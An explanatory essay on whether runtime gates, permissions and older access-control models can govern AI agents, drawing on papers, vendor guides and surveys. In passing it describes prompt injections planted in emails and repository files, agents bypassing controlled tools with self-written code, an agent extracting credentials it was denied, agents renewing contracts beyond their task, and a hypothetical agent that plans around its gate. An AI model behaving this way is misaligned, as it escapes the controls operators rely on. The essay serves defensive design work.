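# Can runtime policy enforcement keep pace with AI systems that act, adapt and scale?

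## What runtime policy enforcement is, and what keeping pace would mean

Runtime policy enforcement means checking what a running computer system is about to do against a set of rules and stopping whatever the rules forbid. Operating systems have done this for more than fifty years, for instance when a program tries to open a file. Companies now do the same with AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out sequences of actions through software tools, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database, editing code or paying a bill. A policy states which actions are allowed, in a form that a machine or a person can apply. A gate is a check that allows, blocks, changes or escalates a proposed action before it takes effect. Gates for agents are already commercial products; AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one on 3 March 2026.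 It is still disputed whether gates can keep pace with systems that behave differently from run to run, change with circumstances and multiply quickly.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical paper on the guarantees a gate can give, uses an example small enough to keep in mind. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money, under three policies:

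- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a fixed cap in a day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

A machine needs very different things to apply each of these rules. For the transfer cap, the gate adds the proposed amount to what the recipient has already received today and compares the sum with the cap. This is a path policy, meaning that it depends on what the agent has already done as well as on the action it now proposes, so the gate has to keep a running total for every recipient and take the date from a trusted clock, not from the agent. For the revocation rule, the gate has to remember only one fact. The personal-data rule is harder. The gate can easily check whether the recipient is on a list, but no lookup can determine whether a paragraph of ordinary prose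 contains personal data, and Ray treats that as a question only a fallible judge can answer.

### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The request goes first to the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. The harness combines the request, the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and, once the assistant has opened it, the invoice into one text. From this text the model produces a tool call, a structured request to do something outside the model. In this case the call names the transfer tool, the supplier and an amount of 400.

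At this point no money has moved. The model has no direct connection to the bank. It has written text that other software must still act on, and the gate belongs between those two steps. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) built a harness around the separation between what the model proposes and what the host application authorises, though they claim no formal safety guarantee.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the gate's work as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. The gate suspends the call, works out the state it would produce, and checks that state against the policy. If the cap is 1,000, the supplier has already received 700 today, and the call would bring the total to 1,100, the gate blocks it. The gate then discards the projected state and returns an explanation so the agent can try something else, such as asking the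 user. If the total were 900 instead, the gate would let the call through, the bank would move the money, and the bank's reply would be added to the text the model uses to make its next proposal.

Commercial harnesses have more steps than this, and their order matters. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a call meets up to six checks:

1. hooks, which are small programs the operator writes and which can deny the call;
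2. deny rules;
3. ask rules, which send the call out for confirmation;
4. the permission mode, a global setting that approves some classes of call outright;
5. allow rules;
6. a callback, a function in the operator's own application that gives the final verdict.

A call that an earlier step approves never reaches the callback. If an operator wrote the transfer cap into the callback but also pre-approved the transfer tool, the cap would not be enforced, and nothing would visibly fail. Anthropic warns about this and recommends putting such checks in a hook.

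### Where a check can sit

Guardrail programs sit closest to the model and screen the text going in and coming out. A second position is the harness, as in Claude Code. A third is a gateway, a separate server through which the harness must send its requests to tools. AWS's product sits there and blocks every tool call that no policy explicitly permits. The operating system is below all of these and handles each attempt by a program to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. The last position is the resource itself. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes protection as a wall around each object, with one door and a guard at it. In the payments example, the guard is the bank, which can apply the daily cap to a transfer whatever route the request took.

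A gate's position determines which actions it can check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and identifies which of them each position covers. A plain gateway covers one, the tool requests that the harness sends across the network. A harness's own permission system covers five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13. Five paths are not covered by any position above the kernel, including background programs that keep running after the tool call that started them ends, and jobs that the agent schedules for later.

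One of those five is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's file-editing tools as a path that harness checks miss, but Anthropic documents a deny rule that stops those tools from writing to a named folder. The documentation still supports their larger point, because Anthropic says there that a script run by the agent can open files itself and write to the forbidden folder. For that case, Anthropic refers users to a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

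Moving every check into the kernel would not solve the problem, because the kernel has too little information about each action. It can register that a program opened a connection to the bank, but it has no record of the tool, the session or the contents of the message, so it could not apply the transfer cap. Actual products also cover less than their position in the system allows. When Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, a kernel-level control, on a fixed set of 15 actions, it checked seven, and the eight it missed included all seven tool calls. Their test actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the coverage map is based on analysis rather than measurement. They also count an action as checked if it passed through the gate, whether or not the gate then decided correctly.

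### What makes the decision

At any of these positions, fixed code, a trained model or a person can make the decision. A rule-based gate uses fixed code or logic, so the same input always gives the same decision. The code can be simple. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses a handful of short Python checks on a tool call's arguments and the current contents of a database. A model-based judge relies on a trained model's estimate of whether an action breaks the policy. It can handle the personal-data rule, but it can make two kinds of error: a missed violation, where it allows a forbidden action, and a false block, where it stops a permitted one. Human approval leaves the decision to a person, who may know things that neither the code nor the model has access to, but who may also make mistakes when tired.

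Where a policy is enforced and how each decision is made are independent choices. Anthropic's Claude Code lets operators attach either a fixed script or a model that exercises judgement to the same hook. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses both methods in the operating system. A fixed profile decides on the system calls it covers, and a language model decides on the rest based on the task.

Instructions in a prompt are not a fourth method. Telling the assistant "never pay anyone more than 1,000 a day" changes what the model is likely to propose, but not what the harness will carry out. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation, where prompt instructions shape what Claude attempts and only the permission settings change what Claude Code allows. Without that separation, a model can act on a claim even after recognizing it as false. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*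 (2026) reports that in 25 of 509 cases where a model carried out a tool call, the same response also stated that the claim behind the call was forged. Other models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did hold back after detecting a forgery, so good prompting and training reduce the number of bad proposals, but they do not put a limit on it.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging a gate comes from a study for the United States Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since otherwise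 an attacker can switch it off. The system must always invoke it. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements.

Anderson found that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system could not itself qualify as the monitor in those cases, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

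The second requirement, which Saltzer and Schroeder named complete mediation, is that every access to every object must be checked for authority. *guardscope* measures this requirement for agents, and most gates meet it only in part. AWS's description of its gateway as a checkpoint that the model cannot circumvent is true only for tool traffic that the operator has routed through the gateway.

Tamper-proofing takes some care too, because an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that holds its own permissions. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, has the application install the rules at the start of a task in a form that no tool's response can rewrite. The third requirement is hardest for model-based judges to meet. A reviewer can read forty lines of code that enforce a transfer cap and be satisfied that they are right, but nobody can read a neural network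 that way, so it can only be tested. Anderson said bluntly that a system shouldn't be called secure just because a team of hired attackers failed to break it.

A monitor can meet all three requirements and still enforce a bad policy, such as a cap that somebody set ten times too high.

### What "non-deterministic" implies

Language models are non-deterministic in the sense that the same request can produce different tool calls on different runs. This does not prevent fixed rules from governing them, because a gate can check each proposed action against a rule without having to predict it. The daily cap holds whether the assistant proposes one transfer or sixty, in any order and for any reason, even if a hostile email prompted them. Ray defines a gate as sound if, for every possible stream of proposals, the actions that take effect stay within the policy. The definition does not refer to probability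 or to how the model works, but it does assume that the gate can establish the facts its rule depends on. That assumption is realistic for the cap and for revocation, but not for the personal-data rule.

Randomness still matters among the actions that the rules permit. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports 156 prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, against each of two models behind the same rule-based gate. Two succeeded against the smaller model and twelve against the larger one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. All fourteen were in a single task, in which the attacker wanted something that the policy permitted. So the gate determined which attacks could succeed, and their success rate depended on the model.

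One test run without problems is weak evidence about how an agent will behave on the next run. But a rule that correctly refuses a given call in a given state will refuse it every time, so an operator can know with confidence what the agent cannot do, even if they can only roughly predict what it will do.

### Act, Adapt, Scale

"Keeping pace" runs together three demands that a gate can meet or fail separately.

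To keep pace with systems that **act**, enforcement must decide on an action before it has an irreversible effect. An alert one second after a money transfer doesn't recover the money. Enforcement can delay some actions. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds a doubtful action while the agent continues provisionally, then releases or discards it. An outgoing email can often be held this way, but if the agent needs the answer to a request for its next step, enforcement must decide before the request is sent.

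When a gate approves an action early, the permission can go stale before the action takes effect. If the user revokes access just after the gate approves an email and just before the mail server sends it, the email breaks the revocation rule even though the gate's decision was correct when made. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends a second check at the moment of commitment. It also recommends that the gate block actions when its monitor is unavailable, except in machines such as vehicles, where a sudden stop is itself dangerous. Caps can fail in a similar way if the gate updates its running total only after a transfer completes, because two transfers proposed together can each pass and jointly exceed the limit. *Agenra* instead deducts from the quota before the tool runs.

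**Adapt** means staying correct as behaviour, tools and models change. Rules that match the wording of a command can easily miss variations. In Anthropic's example, a rule refuses commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code to a shared server, but misses "git -C . push", which does the same thing. An agent that varies its commands can use the second form without malicious intent. New tools are less of a problem where the gate blocks by default, because a tool that nobody has considered starts out forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that default for this reason.

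Permissions change too, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a system that remembers the results of past checks must update them whenever authority changes. *AgentBouncer* saves time by reusing its model's earlier decisions for the rest of a run, but this passes the Adapt test only if revoking a permission clears those stored decisions. Claude Code now applies a changed rule from the agent's next tool call. Earlier versions waited until the agent had finished its turn, which could be many actions later in a long task.

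**Scale** means coping with the number of agents, calls, rules and reviewers, which takes more than computing speed. If ten assistants work for one user and each keeps its own running total, a supplier can receive ten times the daily cap even if every gate works correctly, so the gates need a shared count. Errors also grow with volume. A judge that misses one violation in a hundred lets ten through when agents attempt a thousand. Policies must also be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, as AWS says, and they may no longer be once a company has four thousand overlapping rules.

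Reviewers are probably the scarcest of the four. Lecture slides from UT Austin trace prompt fatigue, the weariness caused by repeated approval requests, to the setting that determines which actions need approval. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* proposes a fixed budget and a rate limit for these requests, and would reserve human review for questions that no policy can decide, such as whether the content of a report is true. A budget protects reviewers' attention, but the system must still block or allow requests that arrive after it runs out. Blocking them stops useful work, while allowing them lets an attacker avoid review by making enough requests to use up the budget.

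## The claim that older security controls do not fit adaptive AI, and the replies

Companies controlled software long before they had agents. They give each user and program an identity and a set of permissions, isolate programs from one another, scan outgoing data and keep logs. Security vendors and several research papers now argue that these controls cannot govern agents. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

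1. Older controls assume that software behaves predictably and that each user or program keeps a stable role.
2. An agent chooses its path as it runs, so nobody can write down its behaviour in advance.
3. Many of the harms that companies fear come from a sequence of steps, each of which the agent had permission to take.
4. Therefore a check outside the agent has to judge each proposed step in the light of the earlier ones.

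*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) states the first premise explicitly. Traditional architectures rely on deterministic entities and static permissions, and they treat departures from expected behaviour as possible violations. But agents routinely depart from expected behaviour during legitimate work.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the fullest version of this claim. In one example, an agent preparing a quarterly report reads customer records and financial data, fetches competitors' prices from the web and emails the result to someone outside the company. The agent has permission for every step. Whether the email is a leak depends on what the agent read earlier, so checking only the database query or only the email isn't enough to detect one.

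They name five properties that separate agents from earlier software. Agents are non-deterministic, and they decide while running which tools to call and with what arguments. Their runs vary from a handful of steps to thousands. Some agents can modify themselves, for instance by writing a function that sends email directly, bypassing the email tool the company controls. Agents also interact. Suppose a bank must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then hands a task to a trading agent, whose answer brings back information related to the deal. The barrier between the two sides has failed, even though each agent stayed within its own permissions.

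These properties don't all support the conclusion equally. Non-determinism, free choice of tools and variable length make it hopeless to verify an agent's behaviour before deployment, because there is no single behaviour to verify. A fixed rule can still refuse a forbidden action at runtime, as the transfer cap shows. Self-modification opens routes around the gate, which is the old problem of complete mediation. The case for a check that keeps a record of earlier actions rests almost entirely on harms that arise from sequences of actions, including sequences spread over several agents.

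Kaptein and colleagues then review five mechanisms that companies already use. Prompt instructions make harmful sequences of actions less likely but do not enforce anything. Access control enforces limits, since an agent without email permission cannot send email. But an agent that may both read a database and send email can leak the database, and a list of permissions cannot separate the harmless use from the harmful one. Guardrails inside the agent run in the agent's own process, so an agent that can write code can in principle bypass them. A content filter can find a social security number in an email, but it cannot detect that the agent read confidential deal data ten steps earlier. Human approval adds judgement, but a large fleet of agents produces more requests than people can review, and somebody still has to decide when to ask and what to show the reviewer.

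They conclude that none of the five can enforce a policy that depends on earlier steps, but their review doesn't quite support this. They grant that a person who sees the whole path can exercise judgement that no policy function can replicate, and such a person can also apply a rule about earlier steps. They also write that access control ignores history "at least in most implementations", so some implementations may take it into account.

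### Who makes the claim

Two of the three authors, Kaptein and Khan, work for Kyvvu, a company whose product is the paper's reference implementation. The paper contains no experiments, and its authors say that empirical validation is the most immediate need.

Companies that sell security products also make this claim. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Traditional Security Fails in the Age of Non-Deterministic AI* contrasts an era when input A led to output B with one in which applications constantly evolve, then recommends the company's own platform, Prisma AIRS. In SC Media's *How autonomous AI agents break traditional security tools*, Bo Li, chief executive of the security company Virtue AI, calls for a central enforcement point that evaluates every tool call before it runs and takes earlier context into account. A commercial interest does not make an argument wrong, and Li's conclusion is close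 to that of Kaptein and colleagues. However, neither the Palo Alto Networks piece nor the SC Media piece reports any measurements.

The vendors also fail to separate the claim that rule-based tools are inadequate from the narrower claim that rules that ignore history are inadequate. Palo Alto Networks makes the first claim, writing that AI threats change in ways that rule-based tools cannot match. Kaptein and colleagues make the second, which is much easier to defend. They propose a rule-based tool themselves, and insist that identical inputs must always produce identical decisions, because otherwise no auditor could reproduce a decision afterwards. Etay Maor of Cato Networks, another security vendor, takes a middle position in SecurityWeek's *Rethinking Security for Agentic AI*, recommending fixed guardrails combined with real-time monitoring and controls that adapt.

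### Old controls at a new speed

Brockway (2026), in *Inheriting the Receipts*, written for the security consultancy TrustedSec, argues that AI does not require a new security paradigm. He says that identity management still controls who can reach a system, data-loss prevention still limits what can leave it, and secure development practices, monitoring and incident response still do their usual jobs. He identifies velocity as the one new variable. Employees switched on AI assistants before the purchasing department noticed, and engineers connected agents to production systems before anyone had written a policy for tool use or a plan for undoing mistakes. Brockway describes a development team in which AI wrote more than 90 percent of the production code and did much of the reviewing, while the team's security checks still relied on a person handling the code before it was committed. In his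 view, the checks were sound but nobody had adapted them.

Research on attacks supports this position. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) maps known attacks on AI systems to the established principles each one violated. It traces an attack that exposed network ports through Devin, a coding agent, to failures of least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its job requires) and secure information flow (controlling where data can travel after it is read). A survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), likewise bases the defence of agents on least privilege and complete mediation, and holds that autonomy makes both more necessary. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes an elaborate new gate but presents it as "the application of unchanged principles" to a changed setting.

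Such mappings establish that the old principles cover agents, which few people dispute, but leave open whether the controls that companies already own put those principles into practice. The classical principles are so broad that almost any failure violates one of them in hindsight. If a company's security product checks each access separately and data leaks through a chain of accesses, the product was inadequate even though the principle of secure information flow was right.

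Brockway's own recommendations also come close to the position he rejects. He asks for three controls at runtime. Each tool call should carry a record of the person or agent that delegated it, and should not run without one. Traffic to AI systems should pass through a gateway that enforces rules on which kinds of data can go where. Agents should receive narrow credentials that expire when the task ends. He calls these the runtime equivalents of familiar controls, but writes that some were unnecessary or too expensive before agents could act autonomously. Kaptein and colleagues also want an external check on each action, but theirs would take into account the agent's earlier actions.

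Some controls, such as a quarterly permissions review or a colleague's quick look at a change before it goes live, work only because events happen slowly enough for a person to notice them. These controls stop working altogether when agents act in milliseconds, but a daily cap that the bank enforces is unaffected.

### History-dependent rules before agents

Security controls could take a user's history into account long before AI agents arrived. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) sets out such a rule for market analysts at financial firms, who must not advise one company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. The firm groups its files by company, and groups competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. Suppose it holds files on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any of them. If she opens Oil Company A's file, she may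 still open Bank A's, but the system must now refuse her Oil Company B's. If she opens Oil Company B's first, it must refuse her Oil Company A's instead. To enforce this, the system keeps a table of who has opened what and updates it at each access.

A second rule covers leaks through other people. Suppose one analyst can read the files on Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read those on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into Bank A's file, the second can read it there, although neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore bar an analyst from writing to one company's file while she can read confidential information about another. Kaptein and colleagues use a nearly identical case, that of the advisory and trading agents, to show why agents need something new, but they do not discuss the Chinese Wall model.

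Brewer and Nash were themselves arguing against older controls. Bell-LaPadula, the leading military model of the time, gave each person a fixed clearance and each file a fixed label, and they showed that it could not express their policy. If one analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over her files, the manager cannot tell from the labels whether that colleague has already read about a competitor. The complaint that access control ignores history was therefore correct about a leading model in 1989, but Brewer and Nash's paper that year also contained a remedy.

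Brewer and Nash attach the access history to the human user, because an analyst could otherwise open the files of two competing oil companies by using two different programs. A gate that starts a fresh history for every session leaves the same gap if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. Brewer and Nash also prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. By the same reasoning, a firm that serves five competing car makers would need at least five agents with separate memories.

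In *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), Abadi and Fournet applied a similar idea to programs. Java and Microsoft's .NET decided what a piece of code could do by inspecting the call stack, which lists the procedures still in progress. If a trusted program calls an untrusted one, waits for it to finish and then deletes a file, the untrusted code is no longer on the stack at the time of the deletion, even though it may have changed which file gets deleted. Abadi and Fournet proposed that whenever a piece of code runs, the program should lose any rights that code lacks, until trusted code deliberately restores them. An assistant built on this principle would lose the right to move money once it had read an email from a stranger.

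Usage control generalised these models. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu let a system keep checking whether access is allowed while it is under way, and let each use change the facts that later decisions depend on. They noted that several authors had already found classic access control inadequate for modern applications, such as e-books, music files and hospital records. A companion paper, *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control* (Park, Zhang and Sandhu, 2004), expresses the Chinese Wall in this form, along with a rule that a clerk may not issue a cheque he prepared himself. Another example is a prepaid phone card, where the system works out how long the balance will last, ends the call when that time is up and subtracts the cost. The assistant's transfer cap is a similar running total, and Park and colleagues say the idea "is not new".

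Companies installed simpler controls. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann recount that Java and .NET adopted the stack-based method, in which code that has finished running can still influence a sensitive operation. They describe the history-based alternative as safe but note that it can stop code that has proper authority. Abadi and Fournet had not integrated their own model into .NET and expected that to be a substantial task. Casbin is a software library that applications use to check permissions. According to its documentation page *Usage Control (UCON)*, the core library does not support usage control, and developers need an extension for it.

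Agent software's default controls are even more basic. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three control which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values the agent passes to a tool, so none would enforce a limit on a single transfer, let alone a daily total. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) finds that two widely used toolkits, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, run an approved call without rechecking that the approval is still valid. It also collects 17 security advisories from three deployed products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them the agent's action went beyond what someone had approved, and in the other five an approval remained in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script.

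The claim is therefore wrong about security theory but largely right about the controls companies run. So a company that needs an information barrier between agents can start from a published security model with proofs, and the hard part is building and paying for the barrier.

Agents add a problem that the older models avoided by assuming that data is labelled. In the Chinese Wall model, every file carries the name of the company it concerns. But when an agent reads a confidential file and summarises it in its own words, the summary has no label. The gate can treat everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential, which is safe but blocks a lot of harmless work. Or it can try to judge from the text whether it is confidential, but that judgment can be wrong, as it can under the personal-data rule.

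### Authority small enough to survive a mistake

Even a gate with a complete record of the agent's actions will miss some violations if any of its rules depend on judgement. Another reply to the claim is that a company should therefore give the agent so little authority that a missed violation does little harm, instead of relying on the gate alone.

Suppose that the judge from the earlier example again lets through ten of a thousand forbidden actions, and that all ten are payments. If the agents' credentials allow payments of up to 20,000 each, the company can lose 200,000. If they allow only 400, it can lose 4,000 with the same judge. Lowering the limit takes a few minutes, whereas achieving the same reduction by improving the judge would mean cutting its miss rate to one in 5,000 and doing a great deal of testing to show that this had worked.

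OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, builds on this idea. It defines an agent's effective blast radius as the harm still possible after the company has enforced its controls. It also defines the reachable surface, which is all the data, actions and destinations available to the agent, and the maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies may have a wide reachable surface. Requiring a person to approve each reply reduces its maximum completed effect, but by then the agent may already have read sensitive data, which could still leave by other routes.

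In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, so every component permits the payment. But a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign contracts. Ordinary payment software would have stopped, because a renewal matches none of its rules. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require separate approval for any new commitment.

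In the other example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, a component that reads structured text. A file in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the agent a weak defence on their own. It expects the repository's policies to block the unsafe changes, and it lets the agent propose a fix but not merge it into the product. The agent may still be misled and waste time, but the harmful change does not reach production.

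The renewal example supports this approach less than it seems to, because limiting authority to the task only helps if something can determine whether an action belongs to the task. A fixed rule could stop the renewal if it allowed payment only against an invoice that another system had already matched to a purchase order. Where a company has no purchase orders, a person or system still has to work out what the user meant in order to recognise a violation. OpenAI accepts that no single layer of control can determine that an action is safe. It also has a commercial interest in selling agents, and its guide leaves responsibility for the outcome with whoever deploys them.

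ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, published a harsher statement of the same view in a post sponsored by the training company QA. The post's author holds that you secure an agent by ensuring that it cannot cause material harm even when it misbehaves. The author also demands a policy check on every tool call, in addition to limits on the agent's authority.

International guidance has moved in this direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for expanding or reducing an agent's capabilities to suit the task, whereas older practice fixed permissions once at deployment. It recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task and check tool access before execution, that companies deploying agents decide which requests need fresh authorisation, and that cloud platforms supply isolated environments with restricted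 access to files and networks.

Standards for AI agents are still in development. OpenAI's guide refers readers to the zero-trust architecture of NIST, the US standards institute, and to the AI Agent Standards Initiative that NIST runs with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also refers them to the 2026 list of top risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, and adds that many such frameworks are still being extended to cover agents. A proposed internet standard for how agents identify themselves and obtain authority is still an individual draft. Brockway also cites NIST and OWASP, and finds that his five familiar controls fit NIST's framework for managing AI risk and OWASP's list of risks for language models. Since both sides cite these bodies, following their guidance does not commit a company to either position.

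Least privilege is harder to apply to agents, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives two reasons. A conventional application is a fixed program with a definite job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent has no fixed program, only a request in ordinary language, and the person who wrote the request may have no security training. The paper concludes that least privilege is necessary, but that specifying the policy remains an unsolved problem.

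Permissions that seem minor individually can also be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. As in the sequence problem, a review that checks each of the agent's permissions separately will miss the danger, which lies in what the agent can get others to do. To know how much damage an agent could do, a company has to look at combinations of permissions across agents, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of agents.

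Limiting what a credential permits works best for money, because a cap turns a large theft into a small one. Some other harms cannot be reduced this way. For example, no comparable limit makes the disclosure of a single medical record a small harm, and nobody can reverse the disclosure.

### Training and the decision to deploy

A gate and narrow permissions both allow the agent a range of actions, and within that range the outcome depends on the model. This is the basis for arguing that safety must also come from how developers train the model and from limits on where companies deploy it.

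Kaptein and colleagues concede the main premise. Their framework assumes that an agent does not model the gate and plan around it, which they considered reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile. An agent with long-term memory, access to its own policy scores and a goal that conflicts with the rules could learn to take steps that each score low but together achieve something forbidden. Against such an agent, they write, runtime governance can catch incidental violations but cannot anticipate strategy. They suggest that the gate might simulate where a path leads before permitting the next step, but leave open whether anyone can do this reliably. Until someone does, protection depends partly on training agents not to look for gaps.

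QA objects that alignment is not enforcement. It describes an evaluation in which an agent that was explicitly denied the credentials for a task extracted them from system memory and carried on, but it names neither the agent nor the evaluation. The objection is sound against replacing the gate with a well-trained model. It has less force against the more modest view that training reduces the number of bad proposals a gate must catch. If a better-trained model proposes a tenth as many forbidden payments, a gate with an unchanged miss rate lets through a tenth as many. OpenAI's guide similarly grants that instructions can improve an agent's judgement, but still requires controls that hold when the agent is mistaken or misaligned.

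Limits on deployment do not depend on trusting the model. OpenAI advises companies to start with a narrow purpose and extend an agent's access only as evidence accumulates that the limits work. Kaptein and colleagues regard restricting or sandboxing code execution as a practical requirement for high-risk uses, because their gate is not guaranteed to observe what a script does. Such limits are probably the most dependable of the measures discussed here, but also sacrifice the most usefulness, since they rule out some of the work that made the agent attractive. A coding agent has to run code to do its job, so sandboxing is the only one of these restrictions that suits it.

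### Where the views divide

Hardly anyone in this debate proposes abandoning gates or least privilege. The participants disagree about how far each can be relied on, which depends on four factual questions.

Kaptein and colleagues think that most of the rules organisations need are simple thresholds, such as whether a certain kind of step has occurred or whether a count has passed its limit, and that compliance officers could write them by filling in templates. One of their own sample rules suggests that writing sound rules is harder than this. It blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Read literally, the rule would let an approval for one email also cover a later and quite different email. The 12 advisories about actions that went beyond their approval show that real products have shipped with similar faults.

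Enforcement also depends on whether the gate can recognise a violation when it happens. Checking a transfer cap takes only arithmetic, and enforcing an information barrier takes reliable labels on data. Recognising that a renewal is a new contract takes some understanding of the task. If most of the violations that worry companies resemble breaches of the cap or the barrier, fixed rules with a memory could catch most of them. The more of them resemble the renewal, the more a company depends on fallible judgement and the stronger the case for limiting the AI's authority.

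All of these writers also depend on the check seeing every action, including Brockway, whose gateway has no effect on actions that bypass it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent writes and runs a script, their gate may register only one step, whatever the script does. Narrow credentials help because a bank or database can apply the same limit to a script as to a tool call.

Finally, enforcement may struggle with a high volume of agent activity. Kyvvu's product keeps a shared record of what all of a company's agents have accessed, but that record takes time to become consistent. Kaptein and colleagues consider this sufficient under normal conditions but admit that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. Narrow authority is also harder to manage at high volume, because each time a task outgrows its original scope, the agent has to stop and ask for more authority,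 and the request goes to a person or to a rule that somebody had to write beforehand.

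## Surveys: how many companies lack controls over their agents

Most of the numbers in this debate come from surveys of security managers. In one survey, agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the large companies. In another, only 21% of executives had complete visibility into what their agents do. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 97% lacked proper access controls. There is fairly good evidence that most companies don't check an agent's authority when it acts. But these percentages describe different groups, some widely quoted figures aren't about agents, and most of the sponsors sell the control that companies in their survey lacked.

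### Who asked, and whom

The 65% comes from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the results, and *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, a press release from the sponsor, Cequence Security, describes the sample. The 97% comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. For this annual report, the Ponemon Institute interviews people at organisations that have recently suffered a data breach. IBM has since published a 2026 edition, which it summarises in *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

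The 21% appears in a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, the group behind a security standard for AI agents. The briefing also reports that 80% of organisations have seen risky agent behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* covers the briefing. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 47% of organisations are implementing specific controls on generative AI. AWS has also published figures in *Reimagine 2026*, which draws on interviews with executives and is described in Markovic (2026), *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*.

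| Survey | Sponsor, and what it offers | Who answered | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, 2026, reported by Mascellino | Cequence Security; software for controlling agents | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees that are deploying or evaluating agents | Agents that acted outside their intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| IBM, 2025 | IBM; identity and data-security products | People at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Lack of proper access controls on AI, among organisations with an AI-related breach | 97% |
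| IBM, 2026 | IBM; as above | People at 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | As above | 92% |
| Microsoft, fieldwork in 2025 | Microsoft; Agent 365, a system for managing agents | 1,725 data security leaders | Controls on employees' use of generative AI | 47% |
| AIUC-1 briefing, reported by Help Net Security | AIUC-1 Consortium; its own security standard | Executives, in a survey that the article does not name | Complete visibility into agents' permissions, tool use or data access | 21% |
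| Strand Partners, reported by Markovic | AWS; a gateway that checks tool calls | European businesses | A documented approach to responsible AI use | 24% |

The AIUC-1 figures are the hardest to assess, because the article gives neither the name nor the size of the surveys behind the 80% and the 21%. The briefing partly compiles other people's results. It lists $670,000 as the extra cost of a breach involving shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval) and one in five as the share of organisations reporting such a breach. Both numbers match IBM's 2025 report, so anyone who cites IBM and the briefing as separate evidence on shadow AI is probably counting the same interviews twice. The 21% is easy to confuse with Deloitte's figure for companies with mature governance of agents, which is also 21%.

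AWS's report draws on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, held over nine months. Such interviews are a good way to learn how companies make decisions, but a poor way to estimate how many lack controls. The 24% in the table comes from a separate survey that AWS commissioned and the report cites.

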